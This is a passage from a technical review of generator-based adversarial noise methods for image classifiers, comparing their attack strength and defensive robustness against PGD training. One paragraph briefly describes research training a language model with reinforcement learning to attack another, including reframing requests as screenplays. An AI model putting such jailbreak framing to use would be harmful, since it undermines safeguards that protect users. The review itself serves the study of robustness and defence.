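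maximise E_p[ L( f(x + δ), y ) ] + λ · H(p), where H(p) = −E_p[ log p(δ) ]

For a finite set of noises, the entropy H is zero if p gives one noise all the probability and highest if all are equally likely. The weight λ sets how much average loss the attacker gives up for more spread.

Suppose there are only two noises, with losses of 1.0 and 0.9, and p picks the stronger one with probability w. Raising w increases the average loss at a rate of 0.1. Once w is above one half, it also reduces the entropy reward, at a rate of λ · log( w / (1 − w) ). The two rates balance when

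w / (1 − w) = exp( 0.1 / λ )

| λ | Probability of the noise with loss 1.0 | Probability of the noise with loss 0.9 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.973 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.952 |

At λ = 0.01 the distribution has almost collapsed onto the stronger noise, and at λ = 1 it hardly favours it. With more noises, the best probability of each is proportional to exp(loss / λ). *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness* (Phan, Le and colleagues, 2022) derives the same form for a related objective, with the entropy weight written as 1/λ.

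In the two-noise example, entropy depends only on the probabilities, so unlike the diversity losses of NAG and L2L-DA, it would be the same whether the noises differed slightly in one pixel or led to different wrong labels. Noises that fail to fool the classifier also keep some probability, nearly as much as the others when λ is large.

### Three versions of the distribution

An attacker can't list every noise pattern in the budget and compute exp(loss / λ) for each, so Dong and colleagues approximate the best distribution in three ways.

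The per-image Gaussian gives every pixel value its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and produces noise by

δ = ε · tanh( μ + σ · r )

where r is a fresh random number from the standard bell curve. With a budget of eight brightness steps, μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, draws of −1, 0 and 1 change the pixel by 3.7, 6.1 and 7.2 steps. With σ near zero, every draw would change it by about 6.1 steps. The attacker draws several noises, computes the loss gradient for each, and passes the gradients back through the formula to adjust μ and σ. The entropy has an exact formula that includes log σ, which falls without limit as σ approaches zero, so the distribution can't collapse completely.

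This search starts again for every image, as PGD does. In training, it takes seven steps with five draws each, so it computes 35 gradients per image, compared with seven for PGD. The Gaussian also varies each pixel independently around one centre, so it can't cover several separate peaks of the loss.

The Gaussian generator avoids the search. It is a network that takes the image and outputs μ and σ for every pixel value, and the same formula then produces the noise. Training needs only one draw per image.

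The latent-code generator takes the image and 64 random numbers between −1 and 1, and outputs the noise directly. Its pixels can vary together, and their distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian. The drawback is that no formula gives its entropy. Dong and colleagues instead maximise a lower bound, using a second network q that tries to recover the latent code z from the noise:

H(p) ≥ average of log q( z | g(z; x) ) + constant

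If the generator ignored its code, q could only guess, and the reward would be low. The bound comes from two ways of writing the information that the noise and the code share:

H(δ) − H(δ | z) = H(z) − H(z | δ)

H(z) is constant because the codes always come from the same distribution. The proof treats H(δ | z) as constant too, as if each output had a fixed, tiny amount of randomness. Raising the entropy of the noise is then the same as lowering H(z | δ), the uncertainty about the code once the noise is known. An imperfect q overestimates that uncertainty, so the result is a lower bound on the entropy of the noise.

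The bound doesn't require large differences between noises, though. A generator could encode z in faint pixel changes and still get a high reward if q could recover z from them. L2L-DA's ratio avoids this weakness because it rewards distance directly.

Both generators also receive two loss gradients, one at the clean image and one at the image after a full FGSM step. Dong and colleagues added the gradients because Jiang and colleagues had found that a generator given only the image did poorly. To attack a model, both generators therefore need gradients from that model or from a surrogate.

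### Attack strength compared with PGD

For the attack test on CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues retrained both generators for each classifier, which gave them a fairer chance than Xiong and Hsieh may have given L2L-DA. The table shows the accuracy left by each attack with a budget of 8/255:

| Classifier trained on | PGD, 20 steps | Per-image Gaussian | Gaussian generator | Latent-code generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
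| Clean images | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.24% | 9.83% |
| PGD noise | 50.03% | 49.97% | 50.46% | 50.36% |
| Per-image Gaussian noise | 52.18% | 51.96% | 52.71% | 52.82% |
| Gaussian generator's noise | 51.95% | 51.62% | 52.85% | 52.72% |
| Latent-code generator's noise | 52.28% | 51.46% | 52.76% | 52.48% |

Both generators were weaker than PGD in every row. The gap was largest on the undefended classifier, which should be the easiest to fool. FGSM, which uses a single gradient, left 12.05% accuracy there, so the generators did only slightly better than an attack that needs no training.

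On the four defended classifiers, the generators came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of PGD. They did far better than FGSM, which left 58.30% accuracy on the PGD-trained classifier. The generators used two gradients per image where PGD used 20, so this is a good result for amortisation. Dong and colleagues don't report a test of PGD limited to two or three steps, which would make the result more informative.

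The contrast probably arises because adversarial training makes the loss smoother, so two gradients give more information about the rest of the budget. Dong and colleagues measured the sharpest curvature of the loss around each of 1,000 test images, which averaged 1.83 for the undefended classifier and 0.024 for the PGD-trained one. Because the undefended classifier's loss curves so much more, PGD gains more there from recomputing the gradient at every step.

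The per-image Gaussian lowered accuracy more than 20-step PGD did on all four defended classifiers, by 0.06 to 0.82 percentage points. But it used 200 gradients per image, from 20 steps with ten draws each. PGD with 100 steps used half as many gradients and was stronger than the Gaussian on all four classifiers. It left the PGD-trained classifier with 49.40% accuracy, compared with 49.97% for the Gaussian, and its advantage on the other three was 0.23 to 0.36 points.

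None of these tests counts an attack as successful if any of several draws fools the classifier. Such a test would suit the generators, since they can make extra draws without computing more gradients at the clean image. The results of Tashiro and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts help most when they push the classifier's outputs in different directions, which the entropy term doesn't require.

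### How far apart the noises are

To measure variety, Dong and colleagues used an undefended classifier to make a set of noises for each of 100 test images, then averaged the straight-line distance between pairs. The average was 1.95 for the per-image Gaussian and 1.56 for PGD with random restarts. In plots of the two main directions of variation, the PGD noises clustered, while the Gaussian noises were scattered.

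On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, two noises drawn uniformly at random from the budget are about 1.42 apart, and two noises that move each pixel value to its upper or lower limit with equal probability are about 2.46 apart. Both kinds of random noise rarely fool a classifier, so distance is a useful measure of diversity only for attacks that also succeed. The per-image Gaussian succeeds here, reducing the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero.

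Some of the extra distance may still make little difference to the classifier. The Gaussian varies each pixel independently, and such changes may mostly cancel out in the classifier's outputs, as they did with PGD's random starting points. Comparing the outputs or wrong labels from different draws would show whether this happens, but Dong and colleagues compared only pixels. They also gave no distances for the two generators, so the gap between 1.95 and 1.56 is not evidence that a generator's noise is more varied than PGD's.

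### Classifiers trained on the varied noise

ADT is mainly a defence. Dong and colleagues expected that training on a whole region of harmful noise would prepare a classifier for attacks it had not seen. They tested each classifier with six white-box attacks and counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right under all six. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they used a budget of 4/255.

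| Noise used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | CIFAR-100, worst case | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91% | 48.26% | 24.49% | 73.38% |
| Per-image Gaussian | 86.89% | 50.56% | 27.13% | 75.55% |
| Gaussian generator | 87.82% | 50.04% | 26.87% | 75.00% |
| Latent-code generator | 88.00% | 49.81% | 26.80% | 74.13% |

All three versions beat PGD training on all three datasets, by 0.8 to 2.6 points in the worst case. The per-image search ranks first on each dataset and the latent-code generator last. Dong and colleagues suspect that a generator has too little capacity to learn a suitable region for every image. The latent code's extra flexibility brought no gain over a plain Gaussian.

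The robustness of the three ADT classifiers does not appear to come from gradient masking. White-box attacks reduced their accuracy to much lower levels than a query attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs. At its strongest setting, the query attack left accuracy at 55.67% to 56.27%.

The generators' clearest advantage is training time. Training with either one was nearly twice as fast as PGD training, while training with the per-image Gaussian was nearly five times slower than PGD. Most of the difference comes from the number of gradient passes. Training with a generator takes three per image, two for the generator's input and one to update the weights, compared with eight for PGD training and 36 for the per-image Gaussian. The generator's own computation offsets some of the time saved, as it did in L2L.

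### A stronger PGD baseline

In the reviews published by the conference, one reviewer's main criticism of Dong and colleagues' paper was that the PGD baseline was too weak. Other groups had already reported about 56% robust accuracy for PGD training. The reviewer also wanted repeated trials because the gains might have been within the variation between runs.

Across three runs on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD averaged 49.34% after PGD training and 50.94% to 52.45% after ADT, with standard deviations below 0.3 points.

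Dong and colleagues retrained all the classifiers with settings from the stronger baseline, including early stopping, a better weight decay and a larger network. PGD training then reached 54.20% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 55.01% for the per-image Gaussian, 54.58% for the Gaussian generator and 54.43% for the latent-code generator.

Better settings and a larger network therefore raised the PGD baseline by 4.8 points, and ADT added less than one point more. The generators' gains of 0.38 and 0.23 points are about the size of the variation between runs in the earlier trials. Dong and colleagues give no worst-case accuracy for these classifiers, so the only evidence of their advantage over a well-tuned baseline is their accuracy under PGD attack.

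ADT kept more of its advantage when combined with TRADES, a training method that penalises a classifier when its outputs on clean and attacked images differ. With the stronger of two penalty settings, TRADES had a worst-case accuracy of 52.64%, and adding ADT raised it to between 53.66% and 54.21%.

### What the entropy term contributes

Dong and colleagues varied λ only for the Gaussian generator, training classifiers with values of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Larger values gave more entropy and generally better robustness, but robustness fell when λ was too large. They used 0.01 in their other experiments.

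That value can't be compared with the 0.01 that nearly collapsed the two-noise example. The entropy of one pixel value is highest when the noise is spread evenly over the budget, where it equals log(2ε), or −2.77 at ε = 8/255. The total over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image therefore can't exceed about −8,500, yet the plotted entropies lie between −30 and 0. Dong and colleagues probably averaged over pixel values, although their formula sums them. If they also averaged in training, the reward for spread was about 3,000 times weaker than the formula implies.

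Another reviewer noticed that the classifier trained with λ = 0 looked about as robust as the others. The reviewer pointed out that the collapse argument assumes a separate best distribution for each image, so a shared generator may not collapse in the same way, and asked for the same test on the per-image Gaussian. The authors replied that accuracy was about 50% without the entropy term, close to that of PGD training, and that adding the term raised it by more than two points. The published paper still includes the test only for the Gaussian generator, so the term's effect on the other two versions is unknown.

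A comparison with L2L gives further support to training on varied noise. Dong and colleagues could not reproduce L2L's published results, so they retrained it with their own settings, the same classifier design and the same generator architecture:

| Noise used in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2L | 88.15% | 65.50% | 48.55% | 47.14% | 49.22% |
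| Gaussian generator | 87.82% | 62.42% | 51.95% | 51.26% | 51.75% |
| Latent-code generator | 88.00% | 64.89% | 52.28% | 51.23% | 52.65% |

L2L produces one noise per image, and its classifier was about four points less accurate under 100 steps of PGD. It did best under FGSM, the weakest attack, which suggests that it adapted too closely to a narrow kind of noise. Some of the gap may come from settings that suited ADT better, since Jiang and colleagues reported 52.12% accuracy for their version under 100 steps.

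The trade-off is harsher in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. Without an entropy term, the attacker's entropy fell steadily. Adding the term made the attacks modestly more diverse but lowered their success rate by about ten percentage points, and giving it too much weight made the entropy grow out of control. Much of the added variety was in surface framing, such as presenting a request as a screenplay or a training course, while the underlying strategies stayed fairly narrow.

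### Later results under AutoAttack

One of the paper's reviewers objected that ADT also trains on a single attack, one that works on distributions, and that a future attack might defeat ADT. After reading the reply, the reviewer still saw no theoretical reason why entropy should balance variety and strength well.

Phan and colleagues later tested the two Gaussian versions with AutoAttack, using a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-18:

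| Training method | Clean | PGD, 200 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.36% | 52.21% | 49.00% |
| TRADES | 81.64% | 53.11% | 49.77% |
| ADT, per-image Gaussian | 83.02% | 45.80% | 45.80% |
| ADT, Gaussian generator | 84.11% | 46.10% | 44.50% |
| Phan and colleagues' method | 84.13% | 53.18% | 49.94% |

ADT was 3.2 to 4.5 points below PGD training under AutoAttack, the reverse of the original result. The ADT classifiers were already more than six points behind under 200 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack lowered their accuracy less than that of the PGD-trained classifier, so it did not uncover a weakness that PGD had missed. The reversal must therefore come from how the two groups trained the classifiers. Phan and colleagues were promoting a rival method and used the same training settings throughout, which may not have suited ADT. The identical figures of 45.80% are also odd, because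 AutoAttack normally finds at least a few images that PGD misses.

Even so, these results make it doubtful that ADT's advantage carries over to other classifiers and settings. Training a larger classifier with ADT and tuned settings, then testing it with AutoAttack, would provide better evidence.

Phan and colleagues' method also trains on varied noise, but it samples more directly from a distribution of the exp( loss / λ ) kind. For each image, it moves a group of noises up the loss gradient while an extra term pushes them apart. Unlike a single Gaussian, such a group can spread over several peaks. Under AutoAttack, the method beat PGD training by 0.94 points and TRADES by 0.17, although its other changes to the training loss may account for the gain. Larger networks and more data have brought much bigger improvements. One 2021 entry on RobustBench, a very large network trained with 100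 million synthetic images, has a robust accuracy of 66.10%.

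## Robustness-via-Synthesis and the Meta Noise Generator: varied noise for training defences

L2L-DA and ADT train their generators to raise the classifier's loss, as an attack does. Two other systems use a generator only to train a classifier, with different objectives. *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, by Baytaş and Deb, trains its generator to produce noise that shifts the classifier's internal features. The Meta Noise Generator, which Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) introduced in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, is trained to produce noise that makes the classifier better at resisting other attacks after training on it. In both systems, the noise can be useful even if it is not the strongest available.

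### Noise from random numbers alone

Baytaş and Deb's generator turns 640 random numbers into noise for a 32-by-32-pixel image. Like NAG, it doesn't receive the image. It also doesn't receive the label or a loss gradient. Baytaş and Deb chose this design because they wanted varied noise and expected a generator that receives the image to converge on one subtle pattern around it.

Training still passes gradients back through the classifier to the generator. Each batch needs one backward pass to update the generator and one to update the classifier, compared with eight for seven-step PGD training. Baytaş and Deb give no training times.

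### The optimal transport distance

The generator's reward is the optimal transport distance between the features of a batch of clean images and the features of the same images with noise. The distance is the lowest average cost of pairing each clean image with a noisy one, where the cost of a pair is the squared distance between their features. (The exact definition also allows an image to be split among several partners.)

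Suppose the classifier has a single feature, which is 0 for a clean cat photograph and 10 for a clean dog photograph:

| Noisy cat | Noisy dog | Cost, each with its own original | Cost, pairs crossed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 49 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 125 | 25 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the noise makes the cat look exactly like a dog to the classifier and the dog exactly like a cat. Both labels flip, but the distance is zero because it doesn't depend on which noisy image came from which original. The middle row has the highest reward, although the dog has only moved further from the cat and probably keeps its label. An exact swap is unlikely in a real batch of 64 images, but the example shows that the reward doesn't measure attack strength.

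The classifier minimises the same distance, added to its cross-entropy loss on the noisy images. This trains it to learn features that change less under the generator's noise. Cross-entropy also penalises the swap in the last row. But the classifier can reduce the distance by shrinking all its features, which doesn't make it more robust.

### Accuracy under attack

Baytaş and Deb tested their classifiers with a budget of 8/255. The L2L and L2L-DA figures come from those methods' own papers:

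| Dataset | Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini and Wagner, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 87.25% | 45.91% | 45.29% | 46.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2L, two steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2L-DA | 78.91% | – | 38.39% | 37.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Robustness-via-Synthesis | 94.17% | 57.50% | 48.62% | 27.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 59.78% | 22.78% | 22.44% | 22.87% |
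| CIFAR-100 | L2L, two steps | 60.95% | 31.03% | 29.75% | 32.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Robustness-via-Synthesis | 76.32% | 48.16% | 45.79% | 38.25% |
| SVHN | PGD | 90.74% | 41.38% | 40.37% | 41.60% |
| SVHN | Robustness-via-Synthesis | 95.50% | 60.53% | 53.98% | 46.33% |

The clean accuracy is within half a point of an undefended classifier's on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and within three points on CIFAR-100.

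The robust accuracy is much less convincing. Baytaş and Deb call it comparable to the best methods, but on CIFAR-10 their classifier's accuracy under the Carlini and Wagner attack is 19 points lower than that of a PGD-trained classifier. Lengthening the attack from 20 to 100 steps finds more harmful noise, lowering their classifier's accuracy by 13.7 points and the PGD-trained one's by 0.5. Even 27.54% is therefore probably too high an estimate of its robust accuracy. The paper doesn't report results from AutoAttack or an equally strong test.

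The leads on CIFAR-100 and SVHN may shrink for the same reason. The best CIFAR-100 classifier in Dong and colleagues' study kept only 27.13% accuracy in the worst case over six attacks, so the 38.25% measured under a single attack should be checked with a stronger test.

Baytaş and Deb's classifier, trained on varied noise, did worse than a PGD-trained one against an unfamiliar generator, AdvGAN, which they trained to attack each classifier. This was true on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 their classifier kept 72.44% accuracy, compared with 84.98% for the PGD-trained one. PGD noise built on an undefended surrogate also lowered its accuracy by 23 points. In Xiong and Hsieh's tests, which used a different network, such noise lowered a PGD-trained classifier's accuracy by only about one point.

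Most of the robustness the system does have comes from the transport term in the classifier's loss. Without it, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell from 57.50% to 24.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.53% to 6.66% on SVHN, even though the generator still supplied noise. Baytaş and Deb didn't test the term with PGD noise in place of the generator's. An earlier defence called feature scattering comes close to that test, since it maximises a similar distance with one gradient step per batch. Its published accuracy under the same Carlini and Wagner attack is 60.60%, but that figure is also doubtful because it exceeds the AutoAttack score of the best RobustBench entry from 2019.

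### Does PGD noise vary too little?

Baytaş and Deb argue that PGD pushes images in similar directions, so a classifier trained on its noise overfits to it, but they don't measure this. To test diversity, they made 100 noisy versions of each CIFAR-10 test image with their own generator and recorded how far each version's features lay from those of the clean image. The spread of these distances stayed roughly constant during training. They didn't run this test on PGD. The spread is also a poor measure of variety, because noises that move the features equally far in 100 different directions would have a spread of zero.

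Earlier results support only part of the claim. PGD's restarts vary the pixels a great deal, but its random starting points barely change the classifier's outputs. Neither result shows that a lack of variety causes overfitting.

The best evidence for that link comes from a different kind of budget, which limits the total change summed over all pixel values. Training on ordinary PGD noise within such a budget tends to fail, and one earlier attempt produced a classifier with less than 8% robust accuracy. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) suspect that ordinary PGD always changes about the same number of pixel values, so the classifier never trains on the other kinds of noise the budget allows. They adapted APGD to vary that number as it runs. A classifier trained with it kept 60.3% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for this budget. They say they have no final explanation, and their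 attack is also stronger than ordinary PGD, so variety may not fully explain the improvement. They solved the problem with a better gradient attack, without a generator.

### Several kinds of budget

Madaan and colleagues wanted one classifier to resist noise within three kinds of budget. On CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, the limits were:

- 8/255 for the change to any one value (the ℓ∞ budget used so far);
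- 128/255, or about 0.5, for the straight-line length of the noise (ℓ2);
- 2000/255, or about 7.8, for the total change (ℓ1).

None of these budgets contains another. Noise that moves every value by 8/255 has a total change of 96 and a length of 1.7, so it breaks both of the other limits. Noise that turns seven values from 0 to 1 has a total change of only 7, but its length is 2.6 and its largest single change is 1.

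A classifier trained for one budget can therefore be weak against attacks within another. In Madaan and colleagues' tests, PGD training with the per-value budget gave 44.9% accuracy against attacks within that budget and 26.2% against attacks within the total-change budget. Running all three attacks on every image and training on the strongest noise, or on all of it, can address this but takes about three times as much computation.

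### Noise that helps the classifier learn

The Meta Noise Generator takes an image and a latent code and outputs noise, which the system projects into one of the three budgets. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Choose one of the three attacks at random and run it on the batch.
2. Add the generator's noise to the same clean images, within the same budget.
3. Make a temporary copy of the classifier and train it for one step on the generator's images.
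4. Measure the copy's loss on the attacked images from step 1, and update the generator to lower it.
5. Discard the copy. Make new noise with the updated generator and train the real classifier.

This is meta-learning, because the generator learns from the effect that its noise has on another network's training. Write θ for the classifier's weights, α for the learning rate, and L_gen and L_att for the losses on the generator's images and the attacked images. For a small α, the loss measured in step 4 is approximately

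L_att(θ) − α · ( ∇L_gen(θ) · ∇L_att(θ) )

These gradients are taken with respect to the classifier's weights. The generator lowers this loss by making the two gradients point the same way, so that training the classifier on its noise also helps defend against the attack. Noise that doesn't affect the classifier's loss gives almost no gradient, so the objective still somewhat favours harmful noise. But it doesn't reward different noise for different codes, and Madaan and colleagues don't measure how much the noise varies.

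In step 5 the real classifier minimises its cross-entropy on the attacked images plus 12 times a consistency loss. The consistency loss compares the classifier's probabilities for the clean, attacked and generated versions of an image:

consistency loss = ⅓ · [ KL(clean, M) + KL(attacked, M) + KL(generated, M) ]

M is the average of the three sets of probabilities, and KL is a standard measure of how far one set is from another. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, 0.3 on the attacked image and 0.6 on the generated image. M is then 0.6 for that class, and the loss is 0.137. Multiplied by 12, the loss is 1.64, which is larger than the cross-entropy of 1.20 on the attacked image. The classifier can also reduce this loss by becoming less confident on clean images, which may explain why clean accuracy drops.

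### Accuracy and training time

Madaan and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, where "worst case" counts only the images that the classifier gets right within all three budgets:

| Training method | Clean | Per-value budget | Length budget | Total-change budget | Worst case | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, per-value budget only | 86.8% | 44.9% | 55.0% | 26.2% | 25.6% | 4.5 |
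| One attack at random | 86.6% | 35.1% | 66.9% | 61.8% | 35.0% | 5.5 |
| All three attacks, averaged | 86.0% | 34.1% | 65.7% | 61.3% | 34.1% | 16.9 |
| Strongest of three attacks | 84.2% | 39.9% | 64.5% | 57.9% | 39.7% | 16.3 |
| Multi Steepest Descent | 82.7% | 43.5% | 63.1% | 54.3% | 42.7% | 16.7 |
| Meta Noise Generator | 81.7% | 41.4% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 41.4% | 8.4 |

Multi Steepest Descent runs a single attack that tries a step of each kind and keeps the most harmful. It has the best worst-case accuracy here, 1.3 points above the Meta Noise Generator, but takes twice as long. On SVHN the two are nearly equal, at 34.1% and 34.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the Meta Noise Generator reached 28.1% in 13.2 hours, while PGD training with the per-value budget alone reached 29.4% in 4.3 hours.

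The generator contributes little on CIFAR-10. Choosing attacks at random gave a worst-case accuracy of 35.0%. Adding the consistency loss, with plain random noise instead of the generator's noise, raised it to 40.6%. Using the trained generator raised it to 41.4%, a gain about the size of the variation between runs. On SVHN, the generator added a clearer 3.1 points. Extra unlabelled training images helped more on both datasets, raising worst-case accuracy to 47.2% on CIFAR-10 and 43.8% on SVHN, but training took 79 to 85 hours.

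### Stronger tests

Madaan and colleagues used AutoAttack for the per-value and length budgets, but relied on older attacks for the total-change budget because AutoAttack had no version for it yet. Croce and Hein later used the new version to test one of the team's classifiers with a total-change budget of 12, and measured 51.9% accuracy instead of the reported 55.0%. This correction probably has little effect on worst-case accuracy, because the per-value budget is the hardest of the three for this classifier.

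A retraining experiment is more damaging. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same type of network with each method and tested it with the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack, again allowing a total change of 12:

| Training method | Clean | Worst case | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Noise Generator | 81.3% | 43.3% | 1,500 |
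| One attack at random | 80.5% | 45.7% | 925 |
| E-AT | 79.9% | 46.4% | 921 |
| Multi Steepest Descent | 80.6% | 46.9% | 1,554 |
| Strongest of three attacks | 79.9% | 47.4% | 2,479 |

Random choice, one component of Madaan and colleagues' system, beat the full system by 2.4 points when used alone, and took 62% as long. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Croce and Hein ran the Meta Noise Generator with its original code but gave the other methods a better training loss, and also gave random choice and E-AT a stronger attack. Still, these changes to ordinary adversarial training evidently helped more than the generator did.

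E-AT, Croce and Hein's own method, trains on only the per-value and total-change budgets. It uses one of them for each batch, more often the one that currently causes more errors. It can skip the length budget because if two noises each leave a linear classifier's label unchanged, so does any mixture of them. Mixtures of noises from the other two budgets include every noise of length up to 0.62, which covers the limit of 0.5. The result is exact only for linear classifiers, but the trained networks did resist noise of about that length.

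E-AT can also improve a trained classifier with a little more training. Three epochs on a large classifier that already resisted per-value noise raised its worst-case accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, but its accuracy within the per-value budget fell by 11.3 points.

Training on several kinds of budget also helped against unfamiliar attacks. Croce and Hein tested eight attacks that none of these methods had trained on, including small patches, artificial snow and elastic distortion. Worst-case accuracy over the eight was 2.0% to 8.6% after training on one budget and 10.9% to 15.9% after training on several. The test didn't include the Meta Noise Generator.

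More recent work has found the same weakness across a wider range of attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tested a classifier trained with the per-value budget on 12 types of attack. Its accuracy averaged 61.67%, but it classified only 13.2% of images correctly under all 12. Training on more attacks doesn't fully solve this, because training against one attack can reduce robustness to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measured how training against each of 21 attacks changes robustness to the others, and found that the losses outweighed the gains overall. Training on noise within a size budget helped against most attacks that alter an image's meaningful features, but training on most of those attacks reduced robustness to size-limited noise.

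The latest gains come from changes to the classifier's training. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of the classifier's weights to an existing method for several budgets, and reports the best worst-case accuracy so far under AutoAttack for two sets of budgets on CIFAR-10. *Generalist++* (2025) compares itself with four methods for several budgets, including Multi Steepest Descent and E-AT, none of which uses a noise generator. *Generalist++*'s "union" figure averages the accuracies within two budgets, so it will usually be higher than the true worst-case accuracy.

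## Attentive-Diversity Attack: varied noise aimed at unseen models

In *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022) use varied noise for transfer attacks, which aim to fool classifiers the attacker has never seen, rather than for training defences. Their Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA) trains a generator on one surrogate classifier and rewards it for disturbing the surrogate's features differently for each latent code. They expected this variety to keep the noise from overfitting to the surrogate.

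### Why one path might overfit

Noise can overfit a surrogate much as a classifier overfits its training data. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025), Niu, Xie and colleagues compare the surrogate to the training data, the noise to the weights and the unseen victim to the test data. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) measured the effect on Inception-v3 with one to ten steps of I-FGSM, which is PGD without a random start. Success on an unseen model gradually fell as the number of steps rose.

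Kim and colleagues attribute this to how each attack searches for noise. A gradient attack moves each image's noise along a single path, so it can stop at a poor local maximum that exists only for the surrogate model. A generator that has to find many different noise patterns should explore more of the noise allowed by the budget.

The evidence for overfitting doesn't show that following a single path causes it, though. The momentum attack MI-FGSM, which the 2017 paper proposed as a remedy, also follows one path, yet its success on unseen models stayed high as the number of steps grew. Many later gradient attacks do explore, by sampling random points near the current image and averaging their gradients before each step, but each run still ends with one noise pattern. An attack can therefore explore widely during the search without producing varied noise at the end, and Kim and colleagues'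 argument depends only on wide exploration.

Niu and colleagues favour another explanation, in which noise transfers well when the loss stays high all around it, because such noise depends less on the exact position of one model's decision boundary. They also found that random sampling led to flatter regions but lower peaks, so the noise was somewhat weaker.

### Attention maps as a target

ADA also targets the surrogate's attention map, which shows the regions of an image that contribute most to a classifier's score for a class. If different classifiers rely on the same regions, noise that disturbs those regions on the surrogate should also harm the victim.

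Chen, He and colleagues (2020) had already targeted attention with a gradient attack in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*. They built noise on a ResNet-50 and tested it on seven other networks. Ordinary PGD succeeded on 44.1% of images on average. Pushing the attention map away from its clean state, which is also ADA's aim, raised this to 48.2%. A loss that lowers the attention for the true class relative to the runner-up raised it to 54.1%, and adding cross-entropy to that loss raised it to 57.4%. Attention can therefore be a useful target without a generator or diversity loss.

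The premise has limits. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, replaced the regions that a ResNet-18 relied on with random noise. The accuracy of other convolutional networks fell by up to 30%, and that of vision transformers by less than 10%, which suggests that transformers rely largely on other regions. All five networks in Kim and colleagues' main test are convolutional. Similar maps on clean images also don't guarantee similar maps on attacked ones. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Block Shuffle and Rotation* (2023) reports that attacked images produced different maps on the surrogate and the victim, and gives this as a reason for poor transfer.

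### How ADA computes attention

Kim and colleagues start from Grad-CAM, a standard method for making attention maps. A late layer of the classifier outputs many feature maps, or channels, each of which holds one number for every position in a coarse grid over the image. For the true class t, with score y_t, each channel c gets the weight

α_c = average over positions of ∂y_t / ∂F_c

where F_c is the channel's feature map. Ordinary Grad-CAM multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and discards negative values. ADA keeps the weighted channels separate and then normalises them, so that a few channels with large values don't dominate the loss.

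Suppose an image has two positions, a gorilla on the left and leaves on the right, and the classifier has two channels. After weighting, channel A is (2, 0) and channel B is (0.3, 0.4). One noise halves channel A to (1, 0), and another changes channel B to (0.4, 0.3):

| Change | Distance before normalisation | Distance after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Channel A halves | 1.00 | 0 |
| Channel B shifts towards the left | 0.14 | 0.28 |

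Normalisation gives changes in a channel's pattern equal weight whether the channel is strong or weak. Without it, the generator gains most by weakening the strongest channel.

Normalising each channel by its own length, as in this example, also removes the effect of the weights. If channel B's weight were ten times as large, its values would be (3, 4), which normalise to the same (0.6, 0.8). The loss would then compare patterns of features regardless of how much each channel matters for the true class. Kim and colleagues describe normalising each channel, but their formula doesn't specify which values to use when computing the length, so it is unclear how much of the attention weighting remains.

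### The generator and its losses

The generator is a small U-Net that compresses an image in three stages and expands it again in three more. A latent code of 16 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, enters at every compression stage. The output is multiplied by ε and clipped to the budget to produce the noise. Unlike the generators in L2L-DA and adversarial distributional training, this one takes no loss gradients as input, so an attack needs only one pass through the generator.

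Training maximises

L_cls + 10 · L_attn + 1,000 · L_div

L_cls is the cross-entropy loss on the attacked image. L_attn is the distance between the attention maps of the clean and attacked images. L_div adapts the ratio from L2L-DA, dividing the distance between the two attacked images' attention maps, instead of their pixels, by the distance between the two latent codes. Yang, Hong and colleagues introduced this kind of ratio for image generators in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019).

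Two random codes of this length are about 5.6 apart on average. If both losses measure the distance between maps in the same way, the generator gains about 180 for each unit of distance between two noisy maps, but only 10 for each unit of distance from the clean map. The diversity loss also rewards moving attention maps away from the clean map because, by the triangle inequality, two noisy maps can't be far apart unless at least one of them is far from the clean map. A benefit from L_div could therefore come partly from this added incentive to change the attention maps rather than from variety itself.

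### Results on unseen classifiers

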